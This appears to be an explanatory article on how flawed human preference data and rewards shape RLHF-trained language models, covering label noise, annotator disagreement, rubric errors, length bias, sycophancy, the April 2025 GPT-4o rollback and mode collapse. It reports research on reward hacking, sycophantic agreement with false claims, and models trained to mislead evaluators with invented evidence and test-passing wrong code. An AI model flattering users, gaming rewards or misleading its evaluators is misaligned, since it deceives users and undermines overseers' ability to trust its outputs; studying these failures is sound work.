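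*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that replacing half of the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered a reward model's accuracy on a standard test from 84.3% to 75.7%. For two-way choices, this would flip about a quarter of the labels. With entirely arbitrary labels, accuracy was 53.2%, close to chance.

### When a majority vote helps

The obvious remedy is to ask more people. If three annotators label a pair independently and each errs with probability e, the majority is wrong with probability

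$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

If annotators err independently on a binary label, each with probability e = 0.2, a majority vote of three cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, and a vote of five cuts it to 5.8%.

This calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that annotators are always right on 60% of pairs and can only guess on the other 40%. Each annotator still has an error rate of 20%, but so does the majority vote, because the majority of three random guesses is right only half the time. The majority's error rate is also 20% if all three annotators share a false belief about 20% of the pairs. In both cases, collecting three labels per pair triples the developer's annotation cost without reducing the error rate.

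Physicians' ratings suggest that disagreement depends heavily on how difficult the case is. Borgohain and Mariathas found that consistent differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and the choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or had no identifiable source. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good answers and split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a case more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Clearer cases could therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because these gaps explained about 3% of the variation.

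### Experiments with noisy preferences

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested how much errors in preference labels harm the tuned model. They used a reward model with 11 billion parameters to label pairs of summaries and chat replies, treated those labels as correct, and added errors at controlled rates. They then trained a model with 770 million parameters on the resulting labels by direct preference optimisation (DPO), and used the same reward model to measure how often its outputs beat those of the model before DPO.

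When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, a ten-point increase in label errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This faster decline is expected, given the shrinking signal in the table. The tuned model still won more than half of its comparisons when 45% of the labels were wrong, which helps explain why developers get useful results from very noisy data. When half were wrong, it did worse than before training.

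Gao and colleagues tested three types of label error: random flips, flips concentrated on close pairs, and labels from an imprecise scorer. At the same error rate, all three did similar harm. Keeping only pairs with a confidence of at least 0.8 removed more than half of the data but still improved the results for close-pair errors and the imprecise scorer. It did not help with random flips, which fall on easy pairs as often as on hard ones. The confidence scores came from the reward model that defined the correct labels, so a real developer would have worse ones. Stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its data, generally did not help.

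Another approach changes the loss function. Let L(w, l) be the ordinary DPO loss when the label names w as the winner and l as the loser. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proposes a loss that subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as

$$L_{\text{robust}}(w,l) = \frac{(1-e)\,L(w,l) - e\,L(l,w)}{1-2e}$$

To see why it works, suppose w is the true winner. The annotator records this correctly with probability 1 − e and reverses it with probability e. Averaged over both cases, the terms in L(l, w) cancel and those in L(w, l) add up to

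$$\frac{(1-e)^2 - e^2}{1-2e}\,L(w,l) = L(w,l)$$

so on average the model trains as if every label were correct. The price is greater variance. At e = 0.2 the loss is 1.33 L(w, l) − 0.33 L(l, w), but at e = 0.4 it is 3 L(w, l) − 2 L(l, w), and each individual label pulls much harder in both directions. In the developers' tests, the method beat ordinary DPO and also label smoothing, a common heuristic that adds a little of the reversed loss instead of subtracting it.

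The developer also has to know the error rate, e. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a usual range of 5% to 20%, but Gao and colleagues cite rates of 19% to 37% for crowdworkers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, at 38.97%. It also points out that noise varies with the prompt, which contradicts the assumption of a single rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss in which the chance that a label is flipped depends on the example. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that automated graders' errors are also neither uniform nor independent, although noise seems mainly to slow learning if the reward remains informative.

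### When both raters are right

All these methods treat a minority label as a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines this assumption using the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each rated by four annotators. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody felt strongly. Kappa for preferences in HelpSteer2 was only 0.389 after restoring the discarded ratings.

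The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned each pair one or more causes of disagreement. The table leaves out disputes over refusals.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format | 20 | 32 |
| Ambiguous request | 20 | 22 |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |
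| Errors in an answer | 14 | 24 |

For example, one prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server in the first person and the other displayed its command prompt, both of which are reasonable readings of the prompt. The shares are rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58), but annotators' mistakes clearly don't explain most of their disagreement.

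Standard reward models gave similar score gaps to disputed pairs and to pairs on which everyone agreed, even when the training data included every individual label. An LLM judge named a winner in 73.1% of the pairs with high agreement and 73.8% of the disputed ones. Among disputed pairs in which one answer complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. With this judge, a developer who had deliberately trained a cautious model would lose points for a policy that many annotators supported.

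Raters also disagree because their values and cultures differ. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 language models, often about controversial subjects, and rated the replies. Most participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered, but their answers on whether a model should reflect their own values were spread widely around the middle of the scale. Model rankings also depended on who did the rating. Llama 7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those in Africa. Some of this movement is chance, since samples of 100 people gave quite unstable rankings. These particular rankings also have little current value, because the models date from 2023 and all participants were English-speaking crowdworkers.

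A more lasting result is that no single model suited everyone. In the representative US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four they saw. When 100 randomly drawn white Americans chose the model, the population's average outcome looked better than when a representative group of 100 chose it, but non-white participants did worse.

### What averaging does to a divided group

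Suppose 60% of users want detailed answers and choose the longer one 90% of the time, while 40% want brief answers and choose the longer one 10% of the time. The pooled preference for the longer answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, which gives a score gap of 0.32. This gap implies a mild preference for detail, although every user in the example has a strong preference for either detail or brevity. A 40% flip rate gives the same result in the earlier table, because the formula is the same with the minority's share in place of e. No loss function can distinguish the two situations from pooled labels alone. Setting e to 0.4 in the robust loss would restore a strong preference for long answers and treat every vote for brevity as a labeling error.

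Experts can also disagree in their ratings. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health problems. The intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when ratings depend on the reply and near 0 when they depend on the rater or on chance, was between 0.09 and 0.30 on the eight factors rated. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 5 out of 5 and another gives it 1, the average is 3, a mediocre rating that neither agrees with. Jafari and colleagues describe such labels as "arithmetic compromises". Three psychiatrists can't represent the profession,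 but their ratings show that adding more raters need not produce a consensus.

How to handle disagreement between annotators depends on what their ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement, those who supply evidence about some fact, and those who have the authority to decide. When the question is a factual one, such as a boiling point, a minority answer is evidence to weigh, though it is probably wrong. Outvoting the minority on how a chatbot should discuss abortion is a political decision, whether or not the developer sees it as one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes have to invent an opinion on the spot, in which case neither averaging the labels nor modelling groups of annotators will recover a real preference.

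### Keeping the individual labels

A developer who keeps each annotator's label can at least find the disputed pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a mean and a standard deviation for each answer, with a larger standard deviation for divisive answers. These models predicted preferences as accurately as standard ones (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref). They were better at picking out disputed pairs, though still weak, with a score of 0.615 where guessing gives 0.5 and the standard model got 0.458.

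Such models need more than a record of winners. If ratings follow independent normal distributions, the chance that someone prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every μ and every σ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices alone can't fix the scale of disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gets round this with additional labels such as "good", "normal" and "bad". Zhang and colleagues used annotations that recorded whether a preference was slight or significant.

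Collecting several ratings per pair uses money that could have bought more pairs, and it can still miss small groups. With four random annotators per pair, a group that makes up 10% of the population has no annotator on 66% of pairs. Modelling groups by nationality or age requires personal data, and the group averages can still be misleading because people in the same group also disagree. A lone dissenter may hold a different view or may have made a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studied hate-speech labels, acknowledges that a 2–1 split may come from one person misreading the post.

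Even ratings recorded without error miss a preference if the answers being rated gave people no chance to express it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that many models' answers reflect such similar values that standard data collection misses large differences between people. Its remedy is to show annotators deliberately contrasting answers.

Pooling labels from crowdworkers and experts may do little harm when the labels are used to choose among models. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the crowdworkers and experts who labelled the same MultiPref pairs. The two groups disagreed substantially on individual pairs but ranked the six models identically. This match is largely due to the small number of models, since disagreement of the same size would change a ranking of ten models 86% of the time. Few public datasets allow this comparison, because most publish only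 combined labels.

### Errors in rubrics

Rubrics raise agreement by giving graders narrow questions, but someone still has to choose the questions. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three trained graders wrote their own rubrics for the same business cases. On average, a rubric had 10.7 criteria, and any two differed in length by 3.6. Only 46.7% of pairs of scores fell within ten percentage points of each other, because the graders now disagreed about what the rubrics should contain.

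A fault in a rubric affects every answer graded with it. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to the less essential requirements. The earlier Everest rubric, for example, gives five points for the right temperature, three for an explanation by air pressure and one for brevity. A bare "70 °C" scores 6, and a brief, well-explained 80 °C scores 4. If the expert reverses the weights, so that temperature earns one point and brevity five, the scores become 6 and 8. Training on those scores will push the model towards the wrong temperature even if every grader agrees on every criterion.

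Model-written rubrics have other faults. *C2* (2026) describes a blind check of 80 rubrics written by a small Qwen3 model. Of these, 33.8% relied entirely on vague criteria such as "Is it accurate?" and 26.3% included irrelevant ones. Training the model to write better rubrics cut these rates to 5.0% and 12.5%. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a test on 1,147 difficult pairs in which human-written rubrics improved LLM judges' accuracy by an average of 27% over model-written ones.

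Graders can also misunderstand a sound criterion. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a grader who had not met the community concerned thought one criterion forbade all embellishment, which its designers had not intended.

Reinforcement learning then exploits whatever the rubric omits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares graders that used a rubric with judges that did not. In 304 of 432 comparisons, the graders favoured the trained model while the judges favoured the model from before training. The judges may sometimes have been wrong, but a split this large suggests that much of the gain in rubric scores wasn't a gain in quality. *APTER* (2026) recommends that experts who dispute a score record whether the answer, the automated judge or the rubric is at fault, since each needs a different correction.

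### Ratings outside a rater's competence

Raters who lack the knowledge to judge an answer add errors that more votes from similar people won't remove. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares lay people's ratings of chatbots' emotional support with those of two clinically trained experts. Lay raters fell short mainly where the experts agreed with each other. On how well a reply soothed the user, the experts had a kappa of 0.80 with each other, while the average lay rating had a kappa of 0.53 with the experts' average. The figures were 0.69 and 0.51 on whether the reply helped the user see the problem differently, and 0.40 and 0.41 on how far it endorsed the user's view.

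Low agreement between raters can be a sign of label errors. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated how well assistants' replies supported users' control over their own decisions. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the workers' average more closely than individual workers did (0.583 versus 0.320 on a chance-corrected scale). When the researchers read the disputed cases, they tended to agree with the model, and they suspected that workers had lacked knowledge or time. However, the researchers were not neutral judges, because they had designed the model's grading task.

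High agreement doesn't prove that annotators are competent. Annotators who don't know the boiling point of water on Everest may all choose the longer or more confident-sounding answer, so their errors are biased in the same direction.

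## Shared rater preferences that models learn to satisfy

A developer can average out random mistakes by collecting more ratings, but this won't remove a preference that most raters share. Suppose two answers explain why water boils at a lower temperature on Everest. Answer A is better by 0.5 score units because it is clearer and more accurate. Answer B is 200 words longer, and raters unknowingly add 0.004 units for each extra word. B therefore gains 0.8 units for its length and leads by 0.3, so raters choose it with probability sigmoid(0.3), or about 57%.

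Collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the 57% of raters' choices that go to B. With 100 labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 67%, so the developer can't be sure which answer raters prefer. With 10,000 labels it runs from 56% to 58%, and the developer can be confident in choosing B, the worse answer. Majority votes pick B even more often. One rater picks it 57% of the time, a majority of five 64% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters 93% of the time. If raters gave no credit for length, a majority of 101 would pick A 99% of the time.

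### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

Reinforcement learning can turn this mild preference into a nearly constant habit. Ideal training multiplies the odds of B over A by e^(0.3/β), where β is the drift penalty. A model that at first writes the two answers equally often will then write B 57% of the time if β is 1, and 95% of the time if β is 0.1. Padding is also an easy way to raise the score, since 125 extra words raise it as much as the difference in quality between A and B.

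Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this. Let g measure some trait of an answer, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. Under weak optimisation, training changes the average of g by approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tuned}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g] \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}(g, r)$$

where r is the reward and the covariance runs over the answers that the starting model writes to a prompt. The trait becomes more common if high-scoring answers tend to have it, whether or not it is the reason for their high scores.

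For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting model shows the trait. Suppose agreeing with a user's false claim gets 0.3 more reward than correcting it, and β is 1. A model that agreed half the time will then agree 57% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree 1.3% of the time. The proof assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that fits them as well as possible, so a shortage of data can't explain the effect.

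Under strong optimisation, a few answers with extreme scores can matter more than the average. This can lead to reward over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while perceived quality stalls or falls. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which over-optimised models wrote pathological summaries, and other work in which people's approval dropped once the reward passed a certain level. In the Everest example, raters credited length in answers of ordinary size, but the reward model may keep adding 0.004 per word to an answer of 3,000 words, which no rater has seen and few would like.

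### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user when it should correct or question them. If a user asks, "Water boils at 80 °C on top of Everest, doesn't it?", a sycophantic model says yes, even if it would answer 70 °C when simply asked for the boiling point there.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

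The researchers then looked for a cause in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used the features to predict which answer the annotator had preferred. The statistical model was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

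A more direct test used 266 common misconceptions. For each, Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also mostly chose the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, but they weren't allowed to look anything up. The comparison somewhat favored the false answers, because they came from a much more intensive search for persuasive wording.

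Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, so preference training can't be its only source. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) probably contributed. SFT examples that politely accept a user's premise could teach a model to be sycophantic. Reinforcement learning then increased some forms of sycophancy. But when the researchers used the reward model from that training to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, two of the three forms they measured became less common.

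Those assistants are long out of date, and newer work has made the role of human preferences look smaller. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user is often right. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. On 299 test cases, the model matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. They applied it to HH-RLHF, to votes by users of Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), and to Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

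| Compared with the rejected answer, the preferred one was | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable (%) | 35.5 | 28.4 | 15.8 |
| Equally agreeable (%) | 39.6 | 51.8 | 69.8 |
| Less agreeable (%) | 24.9 | 19.8 | 14.3 |
| Gap, all claims (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims (points) | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The gap is the share of winning responses that were more agreeable than the response they beat, minus the share that were less agreeable. It is small overall, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. The datasets differ most on invalid claims about morals or relationships, where Chatbot Arena voters clearly favoured agreement and Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured resistance. Even if most claims in a dataset are valid, a reward model trained on it may learn to reward agreement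 without learning when agreement is warranted.

Tests suggest that some reward models do learn to favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated 64 answers to each question that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score. Selecting the highest-scoring answer from larger samples made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. Preference training can therefore make a model more sycophantic on some subjects and less on others, and an average over all subjects may hide both changes.

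Some sycophancy arises only when people use the finished model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. Better preference labels might reduce a model's sensitivity to such profiles, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Longer answers

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. Human annotators labelled WebGPT, a set of long answers to general questions. Stack's labels came from upvotes on technical questions, and RLCD's came from a language model told to write good and bad answers.

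To separate the effect of length from other effects, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range. The last row of the table gives the part of the reward gain that remained after this control for length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won (%) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
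| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward gain not due to length (%) | 2.0 | 53.4 | 27.2 |

The contrast is sharpest in the human-labelled WebGPT data. Annotators chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, but the reward model's scores followed length closely, and almost all of the gain from training came from longer answers. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward model learned. Its confidence stayed low on most pairs and rose mainly on those where length could predict the annotators' choice. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. A weak rater preference can therefore grow while the reward model is being trained, before reinforcement learning begins.

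The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that used only length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where L is a target of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. According to a panel of simulated annotators, models trained on this formula beat the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for models trained on the full reward model. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%.

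The simulated annotators were language models that may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. The longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer on average than the ones from the model trained on length. Training for length while limiting drift apparently made the answers more descriptive as well as longer. Some of the preference for length is therefore reasonable, which makes it harder to correct than a pure bias.

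### Confident answers

Confident answers mislead raters most when the facts take effort to check. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5 and another mark specific faults, such as factual errors and repetition. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

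To test the effect of tone, the researchers told models either to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or to respond with authority. They checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves and compared the results with the crowdworkers' marks. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' marks are a reasonable estimate of the truth, but the researchers were not neutral, because they were testing their own hypothesis.

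Across all the answers, perceived assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. That doesn't prove raters reward a confident tone, since good answers may also sound more assured. The evidence that training makes models more assertive is weaker still. At a given quality rating, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models, but the models differed in many other ways. Hosking and colleagues called this evidence preliminary.

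Rating each fault separately doesn't fully avoid the problem. When the researchers showed crowdworkers an answer to the wrong question, the crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual. Their poor overall impression had lowered their judgement of its factuality, and a confident tone can presumably raise it.

### Training that makes errors harder to notice

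Reinforcement learning can raise people's approval of a model without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with human evaluators on two tasks. In the reading task, a model based on Llama 2 7B answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

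The time limits applied only to these evaluators, not to the training data. For reading, one reward model was trained on arguments that people had rated without a time limit, and another on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly judged programs by a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after (%) | Wrong answers accepted, before → after (%) |
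|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed ratings | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The last column is the false-positive rate, measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. With the reward from untimed ratings, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

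The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained model's arguments for wrong options were more consistent and used invented or selectively chosen evidence that looked convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

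In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead. Accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, which links the effect to the flawed rewards. The models were small and are now old, and few people can read a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, so we can infer little from the exact rates about careful experts today. But commercial annotators also work under time limits, and a developer who judges progress by their approval could mistake this kind of change for an improvement.

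### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed product involved ratings from ordinary users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

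The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that in combination they may have contributed to sycophancy. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It said memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

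OpenAI did not blame paid annotators or say that the thumbs data alone had caused the problem, and it did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also said that OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, so it is unclear exactly what was new about the April reward.

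Thumbs-up ratings could be more prone to this bias than paid ratings. Paid annotators usually compare answers under written instructions, often to someone else's question. A ChatGPT user rates an answer to their own question and may well hold the mistaken belief that the answer should correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own prompts, fits that conjecture. But HH-RLHF had a larger gap across all claims, and the datasets differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle the question.

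The tests before release had the same bias as the training signal. A small group of users seemed to like the new version, and it did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good.

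### Remedies and the biases they bring

Developers can control for length by balancing the preference data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. This worked well on the Stack dataset, where the model wrote shorter answers than before training, and simulated annotators preferred them to answers from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted preferences barely better than chance, and on RLCD its scores still correlated with length. Subtracting points for length during reinforcement learning often stopped the models from learning at all.

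Singhal and colleagues had more consistent success at the reward-model stage when they added training pairs that ranked an answer to the right question above an answer to a different one. This reduced the correlation with length on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. Any length control can also overcorrect. If each extra word in the opening example deserves 0.003 of the 0.004 units it receives, B is truly better by 0.1, but removing the full credit would put A ahead by 0.5.

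Expert raters can catch errors that lay people miss, such as a wrong boiling point in a confident answer. But they need enough time, since the students in the programming task accepted bad programs despite their experience in Python. Experts may also share habits, such as a profession's preference for technical language or heavy caution, and a model will learn those just as readily. Recruiting from one profession or through one data firm makes such habits harder to notice, because there is no other group to disagree.

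Fact checks only help with claims that can be looked up. Letting the crowdworkers search the web would probably have helped with many of the 266 misconceptions. Fact checks don't address flattery, needless length or bad advice that contains no false statement. They can also favour answers that claim little, because "the boiling point is lower on Everest" is safer than a specific temperature, so developers have to reward useful detail as well as accuracy. Raters who check only the evidence an answer supplies can still be misled by selective quotation.

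AI assistance can help raters find errors and can apply criteria more carefully than a tired person, but it introduces the preferences of the assisting model and of whoever wrote its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that sound good, such as empathy and social harmony, but seemed likely to make an LLM judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised the values. Randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others, so using an LLM judge doesn't by itself make a model sycophantic.

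An AI rater can also reduce sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before each conversation, Claude 2's reward model selected less sycophantic answers. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. If all endorsing answers earn 0.3 more than all corrections, the smallest penalty that stops reinforcement learning from adding sycophancy is 0.3. The model keeps whatever sycophancy it had before. The method also needs a detector that can distinguish endorsement from neutrality, and training may lead the model to answers that the detector misjudges. Penalizing all agreement instead would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

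Verifiable rewards replace raters' opinions with a check, such as a known answer or a set of program tests. This removes raters' preference for length or tone from the score, and the control experiment with true correctness shows how much that can help. But the reward that produced the misleading programs was also an automatic check. It used only two easy tests, while the full set averaged 34, and the model learned to exploit the difference. Similarly, a check that looks only for "70 °C" gives full marks to an answer with the right figure and a false explanation. A developer who relies on verifiable rewards may improve a model's mathematics and code while its manner towards users still depends on what raters like.

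## Loss of variety in model outputs

A tuned model can answer a question well but give nearly the same answer every time. Suppose 100 users ask it to explain to a child why water boils at a lower temperature on Everest. A hundred teachers might compare air pressure to a lid, a blanket or a crowd, but the model compares it to a lid almost every time. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the mode, the most probable output. Model collapse is a separate problem in which models lose quality and variety as developers train successive models on earlier models' outputs. Generated data can contribute to both, while human ratings mainly contribute to mode collapse.

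### Refitting a bell curve

The simplest case of model collapse replaces the language model with a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Draw 100 samples from it, fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 samples from that one, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean, which lies a little closer to them than the true mean does. With n samples, the expected variance therefore shrinks each time:

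$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2_t$$

For n = 100, the variance shrinks by an average of 1% per generation, so after 100 generations the average is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. A few runs that keep much more variance raise that average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance would remove the 1% bias and hold the average steady, but a typical run would still end at about 36% because the random errors multiply.

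Rare answers disappear in a similar way. An explanation that a model gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples, in which case a model trained only on those samples has no example of it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes an analysis in which a language model trained this way ends up with a single output. Each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability, so the remaining output may not be the best. Sampling at a low temperature, which makes probable tokens even more likely to be chosen, removes rare answers faster.

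Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Nature* in 2024. They traced it to three sources of error: finite samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training. In their main setting, they trained each model only on its predecessor's output. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) cites a later paper that calls this setting impractical. Published accounts of the Llama, GPT and Phi models suggest that developers reuse old data and add to it.

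### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each generation's output is added to the original data instead of replacing it. Vu and colleagues report that the error then stayed bounded. The Gaussian example shows why. If the developer keeps the original 100 samples and every later batch, the k-th batch makes up only 1/k of the data when it arrives, and the expected variance changes by

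$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_k] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n k^2}\right)\sigma^2_{k-1}$$

The losses are now 1%, 0.25%, 0.11% and so on. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, or about 1.64, the expected variance never falls below about 98.4% of its original value. Vu and colleagues cite theoretical work claiming that a π²/6 bound on error holds for all models. A bounded error can still be larger than the error from real data alone, and developers with limited computing power can't train on an ever-growing pool. Vu and colleagues therefore consider training on a fixed-size sample of old and new data more realistic.

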